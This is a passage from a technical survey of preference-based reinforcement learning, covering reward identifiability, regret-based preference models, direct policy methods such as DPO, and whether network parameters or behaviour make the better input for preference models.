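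Theoretical results on whole-trajectory feedback are somewhat reassuring. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses agents that receive one number at the end of each run and extends the analysis to agents that receive only a comparison. The guarantee on the number of samples needed is the same in both cases, although a comparison carries less information than a number.

Misplaced credit can even help. With 1,400 answers from the simulated expert, agents in the robotics tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network gave positive scores to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward, so the agents were rewarded earlier.

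### Different scores that fit the same answers

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many answers the expert gives. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers generated by that model would determine the set of optimal policies. They prove that the usual model, in which people compare summed rewards, is not identifiable in several common settings.

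Preferences between clips of equal length may not determine the best policy when a task's length can vary. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If we add 2 to every step's score, the robot gains 1 point per step, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. But when the two clips being compared have the same length, their totals rise by the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change. Knox and colleagues found that the usual model performed catastrophically on grid worlds with a goal until they added a workaround.

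Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. When a simulated robot fell over, the run continued with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. Comparing complete runs of different lengths also helps, because the constant adds more to the longer run and so no longer cancels. It still cancels if the runs are described by shares of time, because these always sum to one. The weights (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2) then make identical predictions for runs of any length.

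Error-free answers reveal only the order of outcomes, which may not be enough to identify the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is better on average if the prize exceeds 10. But an error-free expert comparing single outcomes will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from these answers which action is better.

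In principle, an expert who sometimes errs does supply this information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expert would mistakenly choose the safe result over a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000. Nobody will collect enough answers to tell these rates apart. If the expert were ten times noisier, the rates would be 29 and 25 per cent, and about a thousand answers would usually be enough. Noise therefore makes utilities identifiable in practice only when the options are close relative to the noise.

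A third ambiguity arises when each clip contains a single step. The discount factor then has no effect on the predicted answers, but it can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known systems for training language models on human preferences treat a whole response as a single step, so this ambiguity applies to them.

### Preferences about order and history

A score can represent the expert who liked variety if it takes recent history into account, but not if it depends only on single steps. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gave their network the four most recent observations instead of one. They suggest a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, for cases where the whole sequence matters.

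Later models change how the steps add up. *Preference Transformer*, which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, multiplies each step's score by a learned importance weight before adding:

U(τ) = Σₜ ωₜ · uₜ.

Here ωₜ is the importance of step t within this clip, and uₜ can depend on what came before. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that the weights are meant to account for a few critical states that decide the judgement. If a robot carries a glass across a room and drops it at the end, the drop can then outweigh everything else. The survey also describes a variant by Verma and Metcalf (2024) that takes the weights from a network trained to predict the dynamics, so the preference data don't have to determine them.

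Whole-trajectory features are a simpler solution when the designer knows what kind of history matters. For the variety example, ψ(τ) could include how many times the agent switched between actions. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a linear algorithm of this kind with a mathematical guarantee on its losses during learning, even though the underlying rewards are non-Markovian.

Both solutions make it harder to find a policy. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Markov property, so if u depends on memory, the agent's state has to include that memory. If only the finished run has a score, the agent gets no feedback until the end, and the optimiser may have to search over whole policies, as the optimiser for the 2011 maze robot did. Memory also gives the model more ways to explain the same answers, which makes credit assignment harder.

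### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

Everything so far assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. In the task where each step earns a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal, one clip might show the robot taking two steps towards the goal and another might show it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. Most people would presumably prefer the clip in which the robot heads for the goal.

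Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead. Let V*(s) be the largest total reward that the agent can expect from state s onward, and Q*(s, a) the largest total it can expect if it first takes action a. The regret of a clip is

Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

The best action has a regret of zero, and any other action has a positive regret. In the example, each step away from the goal loses 1 point and adds a step to the journey, so the clip of the robot moving away has a regret of 4, while the clip of the robot approaching the goal has a regret of 0. If regret replaces summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability of preferring the approaching robot is 98 per cent.

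The partial return and regret models agree when the dynamics are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run until the task ends. They therefore differ mainly on clips that start in different states or stop before the task ends, but they can also differ when luck affects the outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but made a poor decision, and only the regret model penalizes that decision.

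Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Players lost 1 or 2 points per move depending on the road surface, gained 50 for reaching the destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

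The difference is real but modest. A loss of 0.57 means the model typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing. Both models therefore left much of what people chose unexplained, even though the researchers knew the reward function, having taught it to the participants.

The learned policies showed a similar pattern. When the researchers split the answers into training sets of roughly 18 to 90, the regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial return model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always reached it, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. The comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help that model. Without those answers, its policies did worse than random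 behaviour.

The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them, which is doubtful for a beginner judging an expert's task. It also takes more computation to fit, because every change to the reward function changes V* and Q*. Knox and colleagues approximated them by combining the precomputed behaviour of a set of policies.

### What if the usual model is wrong?

The usual method works surprisingly well even though it may misdescribe people. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both models add up a number per step and put the sum into the same formula. If people judge by regret, the fitted number is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), rather than the reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the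 rest.

Using the exact advantage as a reward leads to the same optimal policies as using the true reward. The agent doesn't need to plan, because the action with the highest advantage is already the best. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this result when it treats maximising the usual fit as a legitimate option for regret-based answers.

However, some errors in a learned advantage matter. If the best action in a state scores slightly above zero, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on these scores may endlessly repeat a loop that returns to the same state with a small positive total. Acting greedily on the scores avoids this, so Knox and colleagues prefer it.

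The result weakens one of the main arguments for the state-action model. A true reward function can transfer to new dynamics, but an advantage depends on which actions are best under the old ones. If people judge by regret and the software fits summed scores, a heavier pendulum weight could invalidate u just as it invalidated f. Fitting the reward inside the regret formula separates the reward from the advantage again, although the proof that the reward can be identified covers only the optimal policies of the original task.

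Another response is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses the delivery game to test whether an interface can steer people towards a given preference model. In one experiment, 39 participants saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the answers of both groups who saw them moved significantly towards the corresponding model. This is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could display the true return wouldn't need to learn it.

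Training is more practical. Groups of ten participants learned to calculate either partial return or regret, and both followed their model more closely than an untrained group did. Reward functions learned from the regret group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the untrained group's answers, but the partial-return group's answers produced comparatively poor results. When participants trained on the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause, since regret is harder to calculate and the regret group reported more trouble concentrating.

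Researchers still disagree about which model to use. *SP3O* (2026) points out that the regret model assumes evaluators know the advantage function or can estimate it. It proposes a model between the two that assumes only that evaluators understand how the environment behaves under the policy they are judging. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) favours regret for language models, arguing that people compare a response with better ones they can imagine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the distinction largely irrelevant for language models, because most preference training treats each response as a single decision.

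### Features that leave out what the expert cares about

If two runs have identical features, the model gives them identical utilities and predicts an even split, whatever the weights. Suppose the expert dislikes noise, but the robot's features record only walls, turns and free movement. The expert may then clearly prefer one of two runs with the same time shares, and the model cannot represent that preference. If the robot is noisy mainly when it turns, the fit will give turning a negative weight. The predictions will look good until the optimiser finds a policy that avoids turning but is noisy for another reason.

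A small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) illustrates the same weakness in hand-written rewards. Five volunteers compared clips of robots while the screen displayed each clip's total reward, which they could use to break ties. In pairs like the one the paper shows, most chose the clip with the lower total because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect. A regret model could account for the indirect route, but not for clumsiness that the reward ignores. This problem can't show up in experiments where a simulated expert just adds up the hand-written reward.

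The opposite mismatch can occur when the reward depends on something the rater can't see. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalise large motor forces, which aren't visible in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because the network could not have learned them from raters' answers.

Giving the network raw observations instead of chosen features reduces the risk of leaving out something that matters, as long as the sensors record it. An exoskeleton's sensors may record every joint angle and still miss the pressure of a strap. This gap doesn't affect a model defined over policy parameters. Learning from the richer input also takes more preferences. Wirth and colleagues note that the neural model is more expressive and scales better than its linear predecessors, but needs a large number of preferences.

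## Can preferences act on the policy without a separate utility function?

An agent that has fitted a utility function must still search for a policy that scores well on it. Some methods skip this step and use the expert's answers to change the policy directly. These methods differ mainly in how well one answer generalizes to policies the expert has never seen.

### Inferring the policy the expert has in mind

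Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run looks more like that policy's behavior. The agent shows the expert two short runs that start in the same state, and tries to infer the target policy's parameters from the expert's answers.

The likelihood needs a distance between runs. Wilson and colleagues add up the differences in state and action at each step:

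D(τ, τ′) = Σₜ (‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖).

Let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between a run τ and the runs that policy θ produces from the same starting state. If θ were the target, the probability of preferring τ₁ would be

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | θ) = Φ((d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / σ).

A policy is therefore probable if its runs lie closer to the preferred run than to the rejected one. For example, if σ = 1, a policy whose runs are on average 2 away from the preferred run and 3 from the rejected one gives the answer a probability of Φ(1), or 0.84. A policy with the distances reversed gives it 0.16. If the two policies were equally probable before the answer, the first is now about five times as probable as the second.

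The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small parameters. Multiplying it by the likelihood of every answer gives a posterior with no closed form, so the software samples from it by hybrid Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the log posterior towards probable parameter vectors. To estimate the gradient, the software simulates the candidate policy and works out which of its actions bring its runs closer to the preferred ones. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, but no further answers from the expert. The agent then adopts the most probable sampled policy.

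Like the Gaussian process f(θ), this posterior assigns a number to each parameter vector. But the likelihood comes from simulated behaviour, so two networks with very different weights get the same likelihood if they act alike. One answer can therefore lower the posterior for policies anywhere in the parameter space, even far from the two that produced the runs. The drawback is that every candidate needs a new set of simulations.

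Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing queries. Query by disagreement picks a starting state, draws two policies from the posterior, and shows their runs to the expert if the expected distance between them exceeds a threshold (1.64σ). Otherwise it tries another state. Expected belief change generates many candidate queries, estimates how far each possible answer would shift the posterior, and asks the query with the largest expected shift. It takes about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

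The tests used four simulated tasks. The policies had 12 parameters for balancing a pole on a cart and for swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, 16 for the mountain car, and 100 for balancing a bicycle. The agent learned the target policy in all four, even from random queries. On the mountain car, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs of policies often behaved almost identically. Choosing queries made little difference on the handstand task, because 25 random ones were enough. It also made little difference on the bicycle, where every query started close to balance and bad riding was easy to spot.

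The expert was a program rather than a person. It knew the target policy and compared runs using the same distance function that the inference assumes, plus noise. The results therefore show that the inference works when its model of the expert is correct, but people may not judge by this distance.

The distance function is the weak point of the method. If a robot's log records position in millimetres and speed in metres per second, differences in speed barely affect the distance. The sum also compares runs step by step, so a robot that walks perfectly but half a cycle out of phase can have joint angles further from the target's than a robot that stands still. Wirth and colleagues add that Euclidean distance is hard to use when states have many dimensions, and that a suitable distance may be hard to define when states are not continuous. A linear utility function also depends on the designer's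 choice of features, but their weights are learned from the answers, whereas here the designer fixes them in advance.

Experts also don't always prefer the behaviour closest to the target policy. Suppose an expert is equally happy for a robot to pass an obstacle one metre to the left or one metre to the right. If the target policy always goes left, the model predicts that the expert prefers a collision to a pass on the right, because the collision is closer to the target. If the target goes each way half the time, a safe pass and a collision are both one metre from it on average, so the model predicts that the expert is indifferent between them.

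### Ranking policies by contest

A method can avoid distances by ranking policies against each other. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) builds on an evolution strategy, which draws a generation of parameter vectors, keeps the best few and draws the next generation near them. The strategy uses only the candidates' ranking, not their scores, and comparisons between runs can supply that ranking.

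One policy beats another if its runs win more than half of the comparisons. This relation can form a cycle. Earlier, policy A always earned 3, while B earned 4 in six runs out of ten and 0 in the rest, so B beat A 60 per cent of the time. A third policy, C, earns 5 in four runs out of ten and 1 in the rest. C beats B 64 per cent of the time, and A beats C 60 per cent of the time. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore rank each policy by the number of others it beats. Here each policy beats one other, so all three tie.

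A racing algorithm decides how many runs each candidate policy needs. It keeps a confidence interval around the win rate for each pair of policies, and stops sampling a pair once the interval excludes one half or once it has decided whether to select each of the two policies. It compares every run of one policy with every run of the other, so n runs per policy give n² comparisons.

In the main experiment, each generation had seven candidates, a policy could have at most 100 runs, and the permitted error probability was 0.2. With these settings, the theoretical guarantee requires up to 68 runs per policy, or 4,624 comparisons per pair, when the better policy wins 70 per cent of the time. If it wins less than about two-thirds of the time, 100 runs are too few for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee also covers only one generation of the search.

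This was practical because a fixed rule supplied the answers. The task was to choose monthly drug doses for simulated cancer patients over six months. The rule ranked a run in which the patient lived above one in which the patient died. If the patient lived in both, it ranked a run with lower peak toxicity and a smaller final tumour higher. If each run was better on one of these measures, the two were incomparable. The algorithm counts an incomparable pair as half a win for each side, so it doesn't need the complete ordering that a utility function requires.

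In a version of the task with a lower death rate, this method and another preference-based method kept more patients alive than any alternative, including two that learned from a numerical reward. But the two preference-based methods scored no better on that reward than constant or random dosing. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the reward did not express the real objective.

With a human expert, the main problem would be that each answer is used only to compare two policies, neither of which is in the next generation. The answer also contains information about the two runs, such as that low toxicity is good, but the algorithm has no model that could apply this to new policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a surrogate to answer some of the queries when the expert's time is costly, but this would reintroduce the model that their method omits.

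### Comparing a policy with a slightly altered copy

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) uses comparisons to find the direction in which to change a policy. "Zeroth-order" means the method estimates a gradient from function values alone.

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 in parameter space and form the altered policy θ + μv, where μ is a small step.
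2. Run both policies to get N pairs of trajectories, and ask M people about each pair.
3. Convert the share p who prefer the altered policy's run into a utility difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is ln(p / (1 − p)), so 60 per cent support gives 0.41.
4. Average the differences over the N pairs to estimate J(θ + μv) − J(θ).
5. Multiply the estimate by (d/μ)v, where d is the number of parameters, and move θ a little way in the resulting direction.

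The factor d compensates for the fact that a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient. The method also needs several people to judge the same pair, because a single answer gives a share of 0 or 1, for which the formula in step 3 is infinite. With many fallible judges, the share depends on how large the difference is, so the method can estimate average utility instead of the win rate that Busa-Fekete and colleagues use. It works with random dynamics and with preferences about whole runs, such as a liking for variety.

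The method needs a very large number of answers. Zhang and Ying tested it in a grid world of 25 cells with one policy parameter for each cell and action, 100 in all. Each update used 1,000 pairs of runs and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, or a million answers. In a second set of tests, cutting the panel to 100 judges left the final policy about as good but made training less steady. The theoretical upper bound on the number of answers grows roughly with the eighth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the bound by about 256. The method may need far fewer answers than that, but even reaching the bound guarantees only a policy that small changes can't improve much.

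In effect, each update fits a tiny parameter-space model, a slope along one direction at the current θ, and then discards it. The next update uses a different θ and a different direction. Zhang and Ying suggest reusing old answers through momentum, which averages recent gradient estimates. This should help only while the policy stays close to the policies for which the expert gave those answers. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) extends the approach to cases where the formula linking utilities to answers is unknown, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) applies zeroth-order methods to language models.

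### A utility function made out of the policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO, introduced a way to train language models on preferences with a single loss. The derivation starts from a conventional goal. For a prompt x, the policy should give responses y with a high reward r(x, y), without drifting far from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before preference training:

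maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · E[ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

The second term penalises drift, and β sets its strength. If π can be any distribution over responses, the best one is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The reward is now written in terms of the best policy. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the network in training, π_θ, and defines the implicit reward

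r̂(x, y) = β ln(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The loss for one answer is ln(1 + e^−d), where d is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This is the same logistic loss used to fit a separate utility function, but here reducing it changes the policy directly.

For example, let β = 0.1. Suppose the preferred response is twice as likely under the network as under the reference, and the rejected response is half as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069 and 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.069. The difference is 0.139, and the predicted probability of the expert's choice is 1 / (1 + e^−0.139), or about 0.53.

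The fourfold change in relative probability has moved the prediction only slightly above one half. To reach 90 per cent, the relative probability would have to change by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Small changes to the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) can produce this factor, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both responses have 100 tokens, it is enough to multiply the probability of each token in the preferred response by about 1.12 and divide the probability of each token in the rejected response by the same factor.

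The loss depends only on the relative change in the two responses' probabilities. Ratios of 0.5 and 0.125 give the same 0.53 as ratios of 2 and 0.5, even though in the first case the preferred response has become less likely than it was before training. The implicit reward also omits β ln Z(x), which differs from prompt to prompt, so it can rank two responses to the same prompt but can't compare responses to different prompts.

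DPO therefore still uses a utility function. It assumes that a number for each response explains the expert's answers, and it stores that number in the policy's probabilities instead of in a second network.

### States and actions in text

Researchers describe text generation as a decision problem in two ways. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the common practice of treating the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action. The other way treats the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the action.

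The two agree on DPO's implicit reward. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

r̂(x, y) = Σₜ β ln(π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)).

This has the same form as U(τ) = Σ u(s, a), the additive state-action model, with one score per token.

Whether such a sum can stand in for the reward depends on how the environment behaves. Let V(s) be the best total that the agent can expect from state s onward, after the penalty for drift. For the best policy, each term of the sum equals

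r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

If the action fixes the next state s′, the values cancel from one step to the next. The sum over a finished run is then the total reward minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) also cancels when comparing two runs that start in the same state. In text generation, the action does fix the next state, which is the old text plus the new token. If chance affects the next state, the difference between V(s′) and its expected value remains at each step. This difference is the agent's luck at that step. A lucky run and an unlucky one can then have the same implicit reward even though their real rewards differ. This is why Zhang and Ying argue that DPO's derivation covers only single decisions and environments without chance.

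The gap disappears if people judge decisions instead of outcomes. Under the regret model of Knox and colleagues, luck should not count, so a sum that leaves it out is the right one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) builds on this idea for sequential tasks in general. In a version of reinforcement learning that rewards some randomness in the policy, the logarithm of the best policy's action probability can replace the optimal advantage. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives a version with a reference policy:

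A*(s, a) = α ln(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)),

where α plays the same role as β. The training software adds these terms along each clip, usually with a discount for later steps, and puts the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the earlier example, a robot takes two steps towards its goal in one clip and two steps away from it in the other. If the current policy chooses "towards" with probability 0.8 and "away" with 0.2, the reference policy gives both the same probability, and α = 1, then without discounting the predicted preference for the first clip is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94 per cent, although both clips earn the same total reward. Training needs only the recorded clips and the answers, without a simulator or reinforcement learning.

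The learned probabilities, like any advantage function, apply only to the dynamics they were learned under, and there is no separate reward from which to derive a policy for different dynamics. This limitation matters little for language models, because their dynamics don't change. Each action always adds a token to the text.

### "Defined on" and "parameterised by"

A model is defined on whatever it takes as input and parameterised by the numbers that training adjusts. DPO adjusts the policy's weights, but this doesn't make it a parameter-space method, because its preference model doesn't take those weights as input.

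DPO is a state-action preference model whose parameters θ are the policy's weights. Its input is a prompt and a response, or a state and an action, and θ determines the score they get, so changing θ changes the scoring function. In the Gaussian-process model f(θ), the parameter vector is the input, so a different θ means evaluating another policy with the same function.

A parameter-space model stores pairs of parameter vectors, which are meaningless for a network with a different design. DPO instead uses prompts, responses and a record of which response was preferred, and this data can train any network that assigns probabilities to text. DPO can also train networks with billions of weights because it never has to measure how close two weight vectors are.

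| Method | What the answers determine | Input needed to assess something new | Use of old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process f(θ) | utilities of policies | parameter vector | inform policies with similar parameters |
| Wilson and colleagues | probability that each policy is the target | parameter vector and simulated runs | inform all policies, through the distance function |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | win rates between candidates | new comparisons | help only while those candidates compete |
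| Zhang and Ying | slope of J at the current policy | new comparisons | dropped after each update |
| DPO | the policy's action probabilities | state and action | can train any later network |

Old preferences can still become less useful in DPO, because they compare responses from an earlier model and the current one may no longer write anything similar. Online DPO therefore has the current model write several responses to each prompt, collects new preferences between them and updates the model.

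### Choosing pairs with the implicit reward

Because the policy also serves as a utility function, it can help choose which pairs to label. *ActiveDPO* (2025) treats this as picking a limited number of pairs from a larger pool, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures a pair's difficulty by the difference in implicit reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a two-stage method called active preference learning, which first selects prompts by the model's uncertainty about its response, then selects pairs by how certain the preference is under the implicit reward.

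*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of this method with random selection. This version picked the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and other AI models supplied the preferences. Compared with random selection, this version did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model's responses, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

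Active selection did help in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B, a small model, was trained for harmlessness with a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are already informative enough for a random choice to work well. The selection rule may also partly explain this. A large difference in implicit reward means that the model already predicts the answer with confidence, so most labels will only confirm it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which deals with separate reward models, instead selects near-ties, where the answer is hardest to predict. Oh and colleagues did not test such a rule.

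## Do similar parameters mean similar behaviour?

DPO does not use the distance between two policies' weights, whereas a Gaussian process f(θ) relies on it for every prediction about an untested policy. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag argue that this distance is a poor guide to preference. An expert judges what a robot does, and a small change in the parameters can abruptly change its behaviour. In the APRIL paper, Akrour and colleagues give the example of a robot that tends to turn in one direction, say left, when it meets an obstacle. A slight change to the weights may reverse the tendency, and the robot may spend the rest of the run somewhere else.

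Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour. The maze robot's network had ten neurons in its hidden layer. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes many weights, but the network still computes exactly the same function. There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten neurons, so a typical policy corresponds to that many points in parameter space.

### A river with ten states

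RiverSwim is a toy problem that Akrour and colleagues used to analyse their 2011 method. A robot starts at the left end of a row of states and has to reach the right end. The policy is a list with one entry, "left" or "right", for each state, and in this version every move succeeds. With ten states, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies.

The robot goes right until it reaches the first state marked "left", where it turns back. It never reaches the later states, so their entries make no difference and there are at most 11 behaviours.

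| First state marked "left" | Number of parameter vectors | Furthest state reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1 |
| 2 | 256 | 2 |
| 3 | 128 | 3 |
| 4 to 9 | 126 | 4 to 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 10, but the robot turns back |
| none | 1 | 10, and the robot stays |

The best policy goes right in every state. Changing only its first entry to "left" gives one of the worst policies, because the robot never leaves the start. For the same reason, two policies that both go left in state 1 behave identically even if their other nine entries all differ.

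A kernel based on distance misjudges similarity in both cases. With "left" coded as 0, "right" as 1 and a length scale of 1, it equals 0.61 for the best policy and its useless neighbour, but 0.01 for the two policies that behave the same. The parameter space is also awkward to search. Changing a single entry alters the behaviour only about one time in five for a randomly chosen vector, but every time for the best vector.

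However, the example is a stronger objection to using distance between parameters than to using parameters as an input. A model could award 512 points for going right in state 1, 256 for going right in state 2, and so on down to 1 point in state 10. The total is a linear function of the parameters, and it never puts two policies with different behaviour in the wrong order. So a suitable parameter-space model exists, although learning such unequal weights from a few rankings would be difficult.

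Learning is much easier when policies are described by the states they visit. Suppose the expert has ranked three demonstrations, which got as far as states 2, 4 and 7. The ranking SVM finds the smallest weights that separate the scores of neighbouring demonstrations by 1. It gives states 3 and 4 a weight of 1/2 each, states 5, 6 and 7 a weight of 1/3 each, and every other state 0. A policy that gets as far as state 6 then scores 1.67, between the second demonstration (1) and the third (2). Three demonstrations are enough to rank all policies whose furthest state is anywhere from 2 to 7. These policies account for 504 of the 1,024 vectors.

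The surrogate does not reward reaching states 8, 9 or 10, because no demonstration has visited them. Akrour and colleagues therefore add an exploration bonus for policies whose visited states differ from those in earlier demonstrations. New candidates are copies of the best policy in which each entry flips with probability 1/10, so each copy has at least a 1 in 27 chance of getting further. The proof shows that the software will demonstrate such a candidate once it appears, provided the bonus's weight is small enough. Small parameter changes are therefore still useful for generating candidates, even though candidates should not be judged by the distance between their parameters.

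In a two-dimensional version, the robot crosses a 4 × 4 grid with four possible moves in each cell. There are about 4.3 billion policies, but over 16 steps they produce only 6,334 behaviours that the behavioural representation distinguishes. The preference learner found an optimal policy after about 30 demonstrations, while novelty search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores the expert's preferences, needed about 20. With so few behaviours, exploration alone was enough to find one good policy. Over the first 100 demonstrations, however, the preference learner found about 25 optimal policies and novelty search found two.

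### The maze experiment

The main evidence comes from the simulated maze, where an ideal controller needed about 1,000 of the 2,000 time steps to reach the exit. The surrogate was the weighted sum of time shares described earlier, and two readings counted as the same situation if every sensor and motor value differed by less than 0.45. The ranking SVM fitted the weights to every pair of demonstrations the expert had ranked. The expert ranked each new demonstration against all earlier ones, so 39 demonstrations yield 741 pairs.

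Between demonstrations, an evolutionary search drew seven weight vectors near the best one so far, ran each for 2,000 steps, and scored the resulting histograms with the surrogate plus the exploration bonus. It repeated this ten times before showing the expert a policy. Each demonstration therefore required 70 runs, or 140,000 time steps, that the expert never saw.

The averages given earlier, 39 demonstrations with this surrogate and 140 without one, come from 41 repetitions. Novelty search did worse than either method, although it succeeded on the small grid.

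The parametric variant differed only in the surrogate's input, the vector of 121 network weights. It learned very little and gave no speed-up over asking the expert about every candidate. Akrour and colleagues also compared the two inputs without the exploration bonus, to isolate the surrogate's accuracy, and the parametric version again did much worse. In a second task, where two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the behavioural surrogate reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. They reported parametric results only for the maze.

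### Other explanations for the failure

In 2012, Akrour and colleagues attributed the parametric variant's failure to abrupt changes in behaviour. Such changes would explain the failure, but the experiment did not measure how behaviour changed with the weights, and the parametric model had another serious handicap.

The preference model was linear, so it scored a network as w·θ. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change behaviour, so a correct score must be the same for all 3.6 million orders. A linear score has this property only if it uses one coefficient for all of a given sensor's connections to the hidden neurons, and one for all of the hidden neurons' connections to a given motor. The score then depends only on the sum of the weights in each group. It doesn't capture which sensor drives which motor through which neuron, and those pathways mostly determine whether the robot turns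 the right way. A linear model of network weights would therefore probably fail even if behaviour changed smoothly with the weights.

A nonlinear model such as a Gaussian process might have done better, although the kernel's decay with dimension would have been a problem if the length scale was short. The linear model has a similar problem because random vectors of 121 weights are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.09, so ranking two networks has little effect on the predicted ranking of two unrelated ones. Histograms, however, overlap whenever two runs include the same situations. This difference would favour the behavioural model even without any abrupt changes.

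A smaller input is not an established explanation either. Akrour and colleagues report that the histogram had fewer than 1,000 dimensions, so it could have had up to eight times as many as the weight vector. Many entries may have been zero or varied together, but the paper does not report how many dimensions the histograms effectively used.

A program acted as the expert in the maze. It chose the run that came closer to the exit or got there sooner, and declared a tie if two runs were within 50 distance units or 50 time steps of each other. This rule depends only on behaviour, as the argument assumes an expert's judgement does, so it is a reasonable way to test the representation. The test doesn't show how well either surrogate would work with a person who makes mistakes or judges something the sensors miss.

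In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later used a behavioural representation with a human expert and a physical robot. The robot had to approach another robot whose lights were on. Dividing the camera image into 16 states and allowing five actions in each gave about 150 billion policies, but the surrogate needed only 16 weights, one for the discounted time spent in each state. In each of the five repetitions, after five answers from the expert, the robot had a policy that reached the target. Hand-made states and a known model of the dynamics made this task much easier than the maze, and the experiment included no parametric surrogate for comparison.

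A more decisive test would fit the same nonlinear model to both inputs, on several tasks, and measure how much behaviour changes for a given change in the weights. Until then, the maze result is good evidence against one simple parametric model and weaker evidence against parameter-space models in general.

### When behaviour does change smoothly

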